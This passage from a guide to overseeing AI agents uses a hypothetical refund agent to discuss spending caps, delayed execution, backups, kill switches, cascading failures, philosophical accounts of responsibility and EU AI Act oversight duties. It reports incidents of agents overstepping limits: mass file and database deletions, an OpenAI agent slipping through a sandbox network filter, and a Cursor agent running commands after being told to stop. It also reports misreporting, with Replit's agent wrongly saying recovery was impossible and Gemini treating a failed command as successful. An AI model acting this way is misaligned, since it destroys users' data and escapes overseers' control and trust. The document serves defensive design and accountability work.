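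To estimate the worst case, *v* should be $540, the most the agent can refund without approval, rather than the average refund of $60. A fraudster would choose the larger amount. This raises the capped agent's worst-case loss over half an hour from $1,500 to $13,500. Adding a spending limit of $3,000 an hour to the cap on the number of refunds brings that loss back to $1,500, whatever the size of each payment.

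Software has to enforce these limits because agents can act much faster than people react. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or more than 400 a second. A user who pressed stop after ten seconds would already have lost thousands of files. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, the agent would have deleted fewer than 20 files over the full 100 seconds.

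A rate limit would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database through a single action. Where one action can destroy everything, the retailer has to reduce *v* by removing the permission or making the action reversible. An hourly cap also would not catch a slow failure. The misreading of the return window described earlier causes about $3,600 of wrong decisions a month, or $21,600 if nobody notices for six months, which is nearly as much as the two-hour failure. The retailer can shorten *t* for such a failure only by inspecting the agent's decisions.

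### Delays, backups and undo

Delayed execution gives people time to cancel an action. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately, and the agent used the API. Abdelwahab reports that the delay now applies to both. A delay has to cover every way of taking the action, including old ones that staff have forgotten.

If the retailer held each refund for two hours before sending the money, staff who discovered the faulty update within that time could cancel all 400 payments. Few customers would mind getting their money two hours later. The retailer should hold the agent's email as well, or customers will receive promises that staff then have to break. A delay helps only if someone looks at the queue, so it works best with an automatic alert for unusual totals.

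Backups protect against destruction only if the agent can't reach them and staff can restore them. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be useless. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show weeks before its release. The backup system had also failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, and the makers had to edit the whole season again from raw footage.

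The age of a backup determines how much work is lost. If the retailer backs up its records every night, it loses at most a day's changes in a deletion, or about 333 requests. Staff could rebuild many of those from the payment provider's records, as Crane did.

Restoring an old copy also removes the good changes people have made since. When a Replit user restores a backup, the app switches to the backup's data, and the user needs Replit's help to get the newer data back. The word "rollback" can also mislead, because Replit's rollback by default returns an app's code to an earlier state but leaves its databases as they are.

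Versioning, which keeps every earlier state of a record, allows a more precise repair. If the refund agent wrongly marks 400 items as damaged, staff can reverse those edits without losing the address changes that customers made the same day. Vanlightly's *Remediation* also recommends logging each operation before carrying it out, so that people can work out what to undo. Both methods take up storage and can preserve personal data that a customer has asked the company to erase.

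### Actions that can only be compensated for

Reversing an action restores the earlier state, while compensating for it means taking a further action to make up for the harm. The retailer can reverse an edit to a customer's record if it kept the old version and nobody has relied on the new one. But if a courier has already delivered a replacement to the wrong address, correcting the record does not recover the parcel.

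A refund lies somewhere in between. The retailer can cancel it while it is queued, but once the money has gone, staff have to ask for it back. A late payment may not fully make up for wrongly refusing a refund, because the customer may already have bought another grinder or gone without. A sent email belongs in the second group because, as Vanlightly points out, nobody can unread it. The retailer can send a correction and an apology, but if the email contained someone's address, the recipient still knows it.

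Even complete recovery of data can leave harm that nobody can reverse. PocketOS recovered its database, but people had already lost their Saturday morning standing at rental counters. The sooner other people depend on an action, the less it helps to be able to undo it.

The retailer can reduce the number of actions it cannot undo. The agent should do the reversible steps first and send the email last, after the payment system has confirmed the refund. The email could link to a page on the retailer's website instead of stating the details, so that staff can correct or remove the page. Some companies have a person approve messages. At the healthcare company Garner Health, an engineering manager set Claude Code's automated reviewer not to approve emails or chat messages to other people, according to Vorwerck. That is practical for a programmer who sends a few messages a day, but it would be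 a poor fit for an agent that sends 10,000 emails a month. Using approved templates for most of those emails would remove much of the risk.

### Stopping the agent

The time it takes to stop a failing agent includes noticing the problem, deciding to act, and carrying out the shutdown. Companies tend to advertise the shutdown time, which may be the shortest of the three.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 12 minutes passed between the first question that got through and an alert, which an employee acknowledged after three more minutes. An automatic stop should then have ended the run but did not. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after the alert, so nearly all of the exposure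 came after the agent had been detected.

In November, OpenAI described a new system that halts the output of models across its research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI, *Control Room*). The decision can take much longer. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its staff had 30 minutes to verify whether an alert was genuine. If verification takes the full 30 minutes, a 35-second stop does little to limit the harm from an agent that causes damage every minute.

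The retailer can avoid most of that delay by pausing the agent first and checking the alert afterwards. A false alarm that halts refunds for 30 minutes delays about seven customers. Automatic stops therefore cause little disruption for this agent, and the triggers can be sensitive. A sudden halt is more dangerous when an agent is halfway through moving a database or is controlling an industrial process, so those agents need a safe state to return to.

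Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested four kinds of control: a hard stop from outside the agent, a spending ceiling, a pause that lasts until a person approves, and a breaker that detects repeated loops. For the refund agent, the loop breaker might trip when the same order receives a second refund. Hemingway also recommends that controls fail closed, so the agent stops if the control system breaks down. OpenAI designed Control Room this way. However, a fault in the control system then interrupts service even when the agent is working perfectly.

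A manual shutdown, like the agenda's fixed triggers, has to work without the agent's cooperation. Crane cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. The retailer's stop button should therefore disable the payment key and block new tool calls in the harness. It also needs to handle unfinished work. If the agent is stopped after refunding a customer but before recording the refund, it may refund her again after a restart. Giving each refund a unique number lets the payment system reject duplicates.

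### Failures that spread between agents

Stopping one agent may not stop the damage if other agents have already acted on its output. Suppose the refund agent misreads photos and marks 200 intact grinders as damaged. A second agent, which manages stock, reads those records and withdraws the grinder from sale, and a third cancels the next order from the manufacturer. Both respond correctly to false information, and switching off the refund agent would not reverse their decisions.

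Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, recommend analysing such chains before deployment. Their conclusions come from a three-day workshop of 30 experts, which identified the risk but did not measure how often it occurs. They also warn that each additional step makes it harder to trace who or what caused a failure.

The retailer can help keep errors from spreading between agents by requiring independent evidence for large changes. For example, an employee could inspect a few grinders in the warehouse before the stock agent withdraws the product. Each agent should have its own keys and spending limits, and every record should show which agent last changed it. Staff can then find all the decisions that relied on a false entry. These checks slow the handovers that make a chain of agents attractive, so they are best kept for changes that are large or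 hard to reverse.

Copies of the same agent can all fail at once because they share a model and instructions. A single update could make ten copies of the refund agent start misreading the same policy on the same morning, which would rarely happen with ten employees. If each copy has its own cap of 50 refunds an hour, together they can pay 500, and the half-hour loss rises from $1,500 to $15,000. The cap and the stop button both have to cover all copies together.

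Introducing updates gradually also limits the damage from a shared failure. If a new model version decides half of its requests wrongly, it makes about 167 errors a day, worth $10,000, when it handles all 333 daily requests, but only about eight, worth $500, when it handles 5% of them. The retailer has to run two versions for a while. A short trial mainly catches gross errors, because a rare fault may not appear among 17 requests a day. The retailer's contract should also prevent the vendor from changing the model without notice.

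A second agent on the same model is a poor substitute when the first one fails. An employee settles about 40 claims a day, so fully replacing the agent would take eight people. A more realistic plan is to have software with fixed rules handle simple returns and a smaller team handle urgent requests, while the rest wait.

### The order of work after an incident

Suppose the faulty update starts at 9:00, an alert goes off at 9:10, and an employee presses the stop button at 9:30. With the cap in place, she has at most 25 refunds to investigate. Without it, and with a two-hour delay, she would have 400, which at ten minutes each is 67 hours of work. The steps are the same in both cases:

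1. Stop the agent, every copy of it, and any other agent that acts on its output. Cancel payments and emails still in the queue.
2. Preserve the logs before anyone restarts or repairs anything. Save a copy of the agent's permissions with them. Ask the vendor and the payment provider to keep their records too.
3. Revoke the agent's access, including any keys it may have found or created. A stopped program can start again, and a stolen key works without it.
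4. Repair the damage, starting with harm that is still growing, such as wrong information that other systems are using.
5. Notify the customers affected, the companies whose systems were involved, and any authority that the law requires.
6. Review what happened, and change the limits before the agent resumes work.

If the agent doesn't stay stopped, revoking its access comes before saving the logs. Otherwise, saving the logs comes first, because closing an account or shutting down a temporary cloud computer can erase them. Jenkins and colleagues note that another company may control the records a supervisor needs. They also point out that detailed logs can become a form of surveillance, and suggest letting different people see different layers of the logs. An employee who corrects refunds needs to see the order and the payment, but probably not every photo of the customer's kitchen.

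The agent that failed should not carry out the repair. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini coding agent to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and lost the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo the move, it still treated the folder as real, so it searched for the files there.

Staff should also be slow to believe that data is gone. Replit's agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, and Railway's website showed no backups although the company still had them. Calling the provider early may save days of rebuilding. Staff should save the current state before restoring anything, since an old backup can create inconsistencies. After Crane restored the three-month-old copy, some of his newer customers were still in the payment system but had no account in the database.

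The retailer should tell affected customers what happened to them and what they need to do. A customer who received a mistaken refund needs to know whether the retailer wants it back. A customer whose address reached a stranger needs to know immediately, even if the retailer hasn't finished its investigation. Who pays for the harm is a separate legal matter and should not delay the warning.

The review should identify which limits failed, rather than look for a single culprit. After the television deletion, the broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor". That may be true, but it doesn't explain why an agent could delete the finished season or why the backup failed. For PocketOS, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with an all-powerful token. A useful review would have listed changes for each company to make. The retailer may also decide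 to supervise the agent more closely for a time.

### Testing the shutdown

The only safe way to find out that a shutdown does not work is to test it in a drill. According to Stan, California's governor signed an order in September 2026 telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. A company with a much simpler agent can test its own shutdown in an afternoon.

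The retailer could have the agent issue $1 refunds to accounts that the company owns, then simulate an alert without warning the employees on duty. It would measure the time from the first test refund to the last payment in the payment provider's records, because the agent's own status screen may show "stopped" while queued refunds are still going out. If the last payment goes out after 90 minutes instead of the planned 30, the retailer could lose up to $4,500 at $60 a refund, and it should either fix the delay or lower the hourly cap.

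Such a drill can expose ordinary faults, such as an alert that goes to someone on holiday, an employee on duty who lacks permission to press the button, or a copy of the agent running on a server that the button doesn't reach. The retailer should hold some drills at night or at weekends, and at least one with the control system switched off, to check that the agent stops. It should also restore a backup into an empty system and count the records.

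The retailer needs to repeat the drill after any change to the model, the harness or the payment provider. If an engineer replaces the payment key and forgets to connect the new one to the stop button, the agent could keep paying after someone presses the button, even if the button worked in the last drill.

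## Assigning responsibility among developer, deployer and user

After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder blamed two suppliers, and one of them blamed its customer's AI. Such disputes are hard to settle partly because "responsible" has several meanings, and each side can be right in a different sense.

Suppose a customer asks the retailer to refund a $60 coffee grinder that she received 40 days ago. The refund agent pays her $600, as a result of four faults:

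- The model wrote 600 instead of 60 in the payment request.
- The agenda still contained a 45-day return window from a holiday promotion, which the customer service manager had forgotten to remove.
- The payment key allowed refunds larger than the price of the item, because one of the retailer's engineers had set it up in a hurry.
- The payment was above the $540 approval limit, so it went to an employee, who approved it.

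### Four meanings of responsibility

Being responsible for an outcome can mean causing it, having a duty to prevent it, owing an explanation for it, or deserving blame for it. These often go together, but any of the first three can be true of someone who does not deserve blame.

The customer helped cause the payment, because it would not have happened without her request, but she did nothing wrong. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, gives the example of a scientist who stumbles when a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths but does not deserve blame for them, as she would if she had dropped the tube deliberately.

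Duties come with roles, so the manager had to keep the agenda up to date and the employee had to check the payment. Both therefore owe an explanation, an obligation philosophers call answerability. Whether either deserves blame depends on the explanation. The employee has a poor excuse if she had three minutes and the price was on her screen, but a good one if she had only five seconds.

Only the first meaning of responsibility applies to the agent itself. The chapter argues that it makes no sense to hold present-day software morally responsible, because praise and punishment cannot affect it. "The AI did it" may therefore correctly describe a cause, but it doesn't settle who should have prevented the payment or who must now explain it.

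### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. The best-known version of the argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who was writing about machines that learn while in use. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible only for what she can control. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
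2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer answers for defects. The instructions tell the operator what to expect, so she answers for what happens in normal use.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Its mistakes are not defects, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.
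5. People often can't supervise it, because it is too fast, has better information than they do, or works where no expert is available.
6. Some of its harmful actions are therefore outside anyone's control, and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for them.

Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the delay proves expensive. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines, so he thinks it must find a way to deal with the gap they create in its morality and laws.

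The refund agent fits the third premise only partly. A language model does not usually keep learning after its release, and the retailer can insist on a fixed version, but nobody can predict every decision the agent will make. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a gap can arise even without a learning machine, either from opaque software or from a large organisation in which many people each contribute a little to a bad result.

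The main objection is to the first premise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She cannot control the car during the seizure, but she knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that people can be responsible for a harm they could not control when it happened if they knowingly took the risk.

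This is a good argument against the idea that nobody is responsible for the agent's ordinary mistakes. The retailer cannot predict which of its 10,000 monthly requests the agent will decide wrongly, but it knows to expect about 100 errors. Matthias himself allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a product without a proper warning of its dangers. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody foresaw, or should have foreseen, a consequence. For AI agents, such cases become rarer as reports of failures accumulate. After the PocketOS incident, a company can hardly say it had no reason to expect an agent to use a stray key.

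Other philosophers accept that there is a gap but deny that it matters much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse although nobody was at fault. Society accepts this if engineers have reduced the risk as far as they can, and it could treat AI the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves too much to technical experts, whose idea of "safe enough" may differ from that of the people exposed to the risk. For example, the customers who lose money when the agent wrongly refuses their claims had no part in choosing its error rate.

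Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the gap in blame. The second arises when people can't explain their decisions to each other, for example when a doctor can't tell a patient how she reached a diagnosis with AI. The third arises when a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens, for example because a private supplier built the software. The fourth, in what they call active responsibility, arises when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

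The last gap is the most urgent for the retailer and the easiest to close. A written list of who tests what would keep the vendor and the manager from each leaving a weakness, such as the misread blurred photos, for the other to catch. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) attributes the whole problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology.

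### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. By responsibility he means answerability, not blame. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this answerability strict because it applies even if she did nothing wrong.

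His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver was careful and could not have foreseen the accident, but it would still be callous of him to tell the parents that it had nothing to do with him. They can ask him what happened and what precautions he took, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

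Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something remains after a person fails to do it. A father who promised his children a trip to the beach and could not take them should take them the next day, or at least apologise. A driver who failed to avoid an accident still has reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the people he harmed. Kiener says this is the best explanation of such cases, not a conclusive proof. Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgement, which would excuse the driver.

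Baum and colleagues apply strict answerability to the person who writes an agent's agenda. In their reply to Shoemaker, they argue that even if this person had no chance to prevent a particular harm when it occurred, she had an earlier chance to take precautions. She can justify what the agent did, admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse, or show that the harm was outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these applies, she should acknowledge the failure and apologise. She is open to blame only if she has no good justification or excuse.

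People affected by an agent's decision have the right to demand an explanation, even if nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasoning. If a retailer's agent refuses a customer's valid claim, the retailer should therefore tell her more than "the system decided". An employee can explain which rule applied, what checks the retailer carries out and how it will correct the mistake.

Strict answerability costs a company little and gives customers someone to ask even when nobody was careless. But an explanation does not return a customer's money. Kiener distinguishes strict answerability from strict liability, a legal rule under which someone may have to pay however careful they were. Because explanations cost so little, a retailer could become very good at apologising without reducing its errors. Managers may also treat whoever gives the explanation as the person at fault, which would encourage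 employees to say as little as possible.

### Four failures and two parties

Baum and colleagues identify four ways in which oversight through a written agenda can fail:

- **Specification:** the agenda is incomplete or wrong. The person who wrote it must answer. The forgotten 45-day window is an example.
- **Translation:** the agenda is sound, but the system cannot turn it into a form the agent can follow, or does not apply later changes. The provider must answer. An example would be a manager who deletes the old window while the software keeps using a stored copy.
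- **Compliance:** the system has the right agenda, but the agent does not follow it. The provider must answer here too.
- **Inspection:** nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda. The person in charge must answer if she neglected the logs, and the provider must answer if the logs were unreadable.

These four failures point to only two responsible parties, the person in charge of the agent and the provider of the system, but the refund agent's case is more complicated. Baum and colleagues hold the provider responsible for the system that is supposed to keep the agent to its agenda. The oversized payment key is part of that system, but the retailer's own engineer created the key. Baum and colleagues also assume a single person in charge, so the retailer has to decide for itself how to divide the duties among its staff.

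The list still helps to find out what happened. If the log shows that the agent correctly applied a 45-day window, replacing the model would not change the outcome of the next late claim.

### A proof that responsibility cannot always be assigned

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical argument for something like Matthias's gap. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

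1. Only those who helped to cause the outcome can have a share.
2. Nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which she could foresee the outcome, given what she did and knew.
3. At least one share must be large enough to matter.
4. The shares must add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

They then consider people and AI agents who influence each other in a loop. For example, a doctor might review an AI system's recommendation, and the system might adjust its next diagnosis in response. Let *n* be the number of people and AI agents in the smallest such loop, and let *a* be the lowest "compound autonomy" of any AI agent in it. Compound autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

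The paper argues that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the second condition, nobody's share can exceed that figure either, so all the shares together can be at most *n* × (1 − *a*). They can reach 1 only if

*a* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*.

For a loop of three, the limit is about 0.67. In one of the paper's examples, a group of financial trading agents has a compound autonomy of 0.62, just under the limit. If that rose to 0.70, the shares of responsibility could total at most 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, leaving 10% assigned to nobody. More audits would not help unless they also reduced the agents' autonomy. The limit does not apply if there is no loop.

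Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups. The check shows that their calculations agree with their formulas. They acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the model describes real systems.

The second condition is the hardest to accept. If a drunk driver has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone on his way home, and does, he could bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility under this rule. The shares of responsibility cannot add up to 1 in this case, even though no AI is involved.

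The same difficulty affects the refund agent. If the manager would approve 99% of its decisions, its compound autonomy is at most 0.01, far below the limit of 0.5 for a loop of two. According to the paper, a fair division should therefore exist. But a wrong refund on any one request has only a 1% chance. If the manager and the agent can each foresee it with a probability of 1%, their shares can add up to at most 2%. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that the parties' chances of foreseeing an outcome always add up to at least 1, which is untrue of most accidents.

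The model also allows AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. If only people could hold them, a loop with one person would fail the conditions at any level of autonomy above zero, because that person's share would always be below 1.

Baum and colleagues would reject the fourth condition. They say responsibility is "not a pie", so one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. The manager and the vendor may each owe the retailer a full explanation of the same error. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to groups to avoid the impossibility, which they note disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

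The proof therefore rules out one strict way of dividing responsibility, but it gives no reason to think that nobody can answer for an AI agent. Its focus on feedback loops is more useful. If an agent adapts to its reviewer's corrections while she adapts to its suggestions, it becomes hard to tell where an error began. The retailer can avoid this by collecting her corrections, applying them once a week and keeping a record of each version.

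### The moral crumple zone

The person closest to a failure often gets more of the blame than she deserves. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Vasquez had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

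| | Safety driver | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| What each controlled | Her own attention, the brake and the steering wheel | The software, the emergency braking, the number of people in the car and the checks on its drivers |
| What each did | Looked away from the road | Disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving, cut the crew from two to one, and seldom checked whether drivers were watching |
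| What each faced | A charge of negligent homicide, a guilty plea to endangerment in 2023 and three years' probation | A settlement with the family, but no criminal charge |

The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, concluding that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. But they also criticised Uber's assessment of the risks and its supervision of its drivers. The company had months to restore the brakes or put a second person back in the car, and Vasquez could do neither. Prosecuting only her may have been legally correct, but she was the party with the least power to make later test drives safer.

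When an employee approves refunds, her name is on the approval, so investigators who start from the log will find her first. The people who chose the model, created the payment key and decided how many requests she handles may not appear in the log.

### A test for naming someone

Before a company makes someone responsible for preventing a failure, it should check that she has four things:

- the knowledge to recognise the failure
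- the authority to stop it or have it corrected
- enough time to act
- the means to act, such as a working stop button or access to the settings.

If any of these is missing, the company should supply it or assign the duty to someone else. Jenkins and colleagues set similar conditions for effective oversight and also ask for procedures for escalating and correcting problems. They warn that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important event happened earlier, in a tool call or another company's service.

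Responsibility should be judged over the whole period in which a person could have acted, because looking only at the final moment would excuse almost everyone, even a drunk driver. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car, had almost no time to act in the last second, but she'd had the whole drive to watch the road. Uber had even longer to act.

Whether the employee who approved the $600 refund is responsible depends on her working conditions. If her screen showed the $60 price and she had three minutes, she could have noticed the wrong amount. If her manager expected 100 approvals an hour, she had 36 seconds for each, and the manager should answer for that target because it was under the manager's control. She could not have noticed that the return window had expired unless someone had told her the promotion was over.

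### One owner for each agent

Companies are often advised to name one owner for each agent. Customers and colleagues then know whom to ask, and problems are less likely to go unaddressed because each department leaves them to another. The owner also notices when an agent keeps running after its project has ended.

But a single owner will rarely pass the test for every kind of failure. The customer service manager can correct the agenda and pause the agent, but she can't repair the model and may not understand what the payment key allows. If the company holds her responsible for everything, she becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

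*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people could take on responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring it. Such a declaration can reasonably create a duty to answer questions, but it cannot give the person making it a skill she lacks or access to the vendor's code.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI asks organisations to make people "meaningfully accountable". Tibebu and Shemtaga list this among its main recommendations, along with limiting risks by design, adding technical controls and enabling users to act responsibly. They object that such frameworks assume meaningful accountability is possible but do not say when it is. Under the four-part test, accountability is meaningful when the named person could have prevented the failure or made sure that someone else did.

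The retailer should therefore make the owner responsible for coordination. She answers first when something goes wrong, keeps the list of who controls what, and can stop the agent without asking permission. Others keep their own duties, so the engineer is still responsible for the keys and the vendor for the model's known weaknesses. The contract should require the vendor to answer her questions within a fixed time, or she will have to explain faults she cannot investigate.

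She can also own only a limited number of agents. If each needs four hours of oversight a week, ten agents are a full-time job.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services the previous December. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed the report, saying that the cause was user error, specifically badly configured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. It also said the interruption affected a single service, used for tracking costs, in one region.

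The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts are largely compatible. The agent may have chosen a destructive action, as the newspaper emphasised, and an engineer may have had permissions that allowed it, as Amazon emphasised. Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the deletion, whether a person or an agent ordered it. But this does not show that the agent's choice was sound, or that a competent engineer would have made the same one.

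"User error" also suggests that only one person was at fault. Amazon was Kiro's developer and deployer, and it employed the engineer who used it. It decided how engineers received permissions and whether a colleague had to review changes to live systems. Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for access to those systems. Unlike the engineer, Amazon had the authority and means to impose that rule across the company and prevent this kind of failure, even if the engineer also made a mistake.

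A customer who buys an agent from another company should be cautious when the vendor blames an accident on "user error." If the product works only with broad permissions and the vendor attributes every accident to the customer's settings, the customer bears a risk that the vendor's design created. "User error" is a much fairer description when the vendor offers narrow permissions, explains them clearly and makes them the default.

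### Responsibility for one wrong refund

The retailer can now separate the four faults that helped cause the $600 payment. Each involves different duties, explanations and possible blame.

| Fault | Who had a duty to prevent it | Who owes an explanation | When blame would be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fault: it wrote 600 instead of 60 | The vendor, by testing payment amounts and disclosing known errors | The vendor, to the retailer | The vendor skipped ordinary tests or hid a known weakness |
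| Bad rule: the 45-day window had expired | The customer service manager, by keeping the agenda up to date | The manager | She knew the promotion was over and had time to change the rule |
| Excess permission: the key allowed refunds above the purchase price | The engineer who created the key, and the manager who approved it | Both | A narrower key was available and they knew what this one allowed |
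| Missed review: the employee approved the payment | The employee, and the manager who set her workload | Both | The employee had the price in front of her and enough time, or the manager set a target that made checking impossible |

The table assigns duties within the retailer and between the retailer and the vendor. The customer needs one person at the retailer to explain the mistake and tell her what happens to the money, and she shouldn't have to work through the table to get that.

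Correcting any one of the four faults would have saved at least $540 of the $600. The four possible savings add up to at least $2,160, more than three times the loss, so there is no natural way to divide the $600 into shares of responsibility. The retailer can learn from the mistake without dividing the loss. It should correct all four faults, because the next wrong payment may involve only one of them.

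To complete the table after a real incident, the retailer needs to know who last changed the agenda, who approved the payment key, what the employee's screen showed, and how long she had the request open. Most refund logs would not record these details. If they are missing, the retailer should start recording them before it disciplines anyone, because the employee's name may be the only one in the log.

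## What the law requires and who is liable

Even when it is clear who should have prevented the $600 refund, two separate legal questions remain: who has to pay for it, and whether the retailer supervised its agent as closely as the law requires. A company can follow every rule on human oversight and still owe a customer compensation, or break a rule without harming anyone.

Suppose the retailer sells in the United States and the European Union. The EU has detailed rules on supervising certain AI systems. The US has no general federal equivalent, so courts there mostly apply older law on contracts, accidents and discrimination to disputes about AI agents.

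### Which agents the EU's oversight rules cover

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

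The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because settling returns is not on the list. That would change if the retailer also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, because it would then be assessing their credit. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stresses that classification depends on how a company uses a system. A chatbot that answers employees' general questions can therefore be classified differently from one that ranks job applicants. IAPP recommends an approved note explaining why a system is or is not high-risk.

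The retailer's checks on its own reviewers could also fall under Annex III, which covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A simple count of the planted errors an employee catches is unlikely to qualify, but an AI system that scored her reviews and ranked her against colleagues could well be high-risk, even if the refund agent is not.

### What the provider builds and the deployer does

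The Act divides the work between the provider (roughly, the developer) and the deployer. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
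- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system, tell the deployer which ones to put in place, or do both.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions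 about them. A provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

Article 26 does not mention time, but a reviewer with 36 seconds per decision can hardly have "the necessary support" it requires. The IAPP warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works.

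A checklist could confirm that the retailer has a stop button and a trained employee, but not that she catches errors. Planting errors and counting how many she catches would be a better test, but Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. Its provision on automation bias is also weak, because people can know about the bias and still approve what the machine suggests.

### Whether oversight set in advance is enough

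Baum and colleagues argue that rules written beforehand, such as the refund agent's agenda, are compatible with the human oversight required by Article 14, at least on the face of the text. They match their requirements to the items listed in the article. A log that a person can compare with the agenda helps her monitor the agent, and an agenda that records reasons helps her interpret what it did. Triggers that hand her a decision, and the ability to revise the rules, help her override and stop the agent.

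Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but does not generally require a person to approve each action. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act that calls, where appropriate, for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A spending limit in the payment software fits that description, unlike a written instruction that the model can ignore.

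Other parts are harder to reconcile with their view. People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, and to override its output "in any particular situation". Nobody can override an email after it has been sent, so a company that wrote an agenda and read the log only a week later would struggle to show effective oversight. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the deployer generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, and an agenda could not replace those people.

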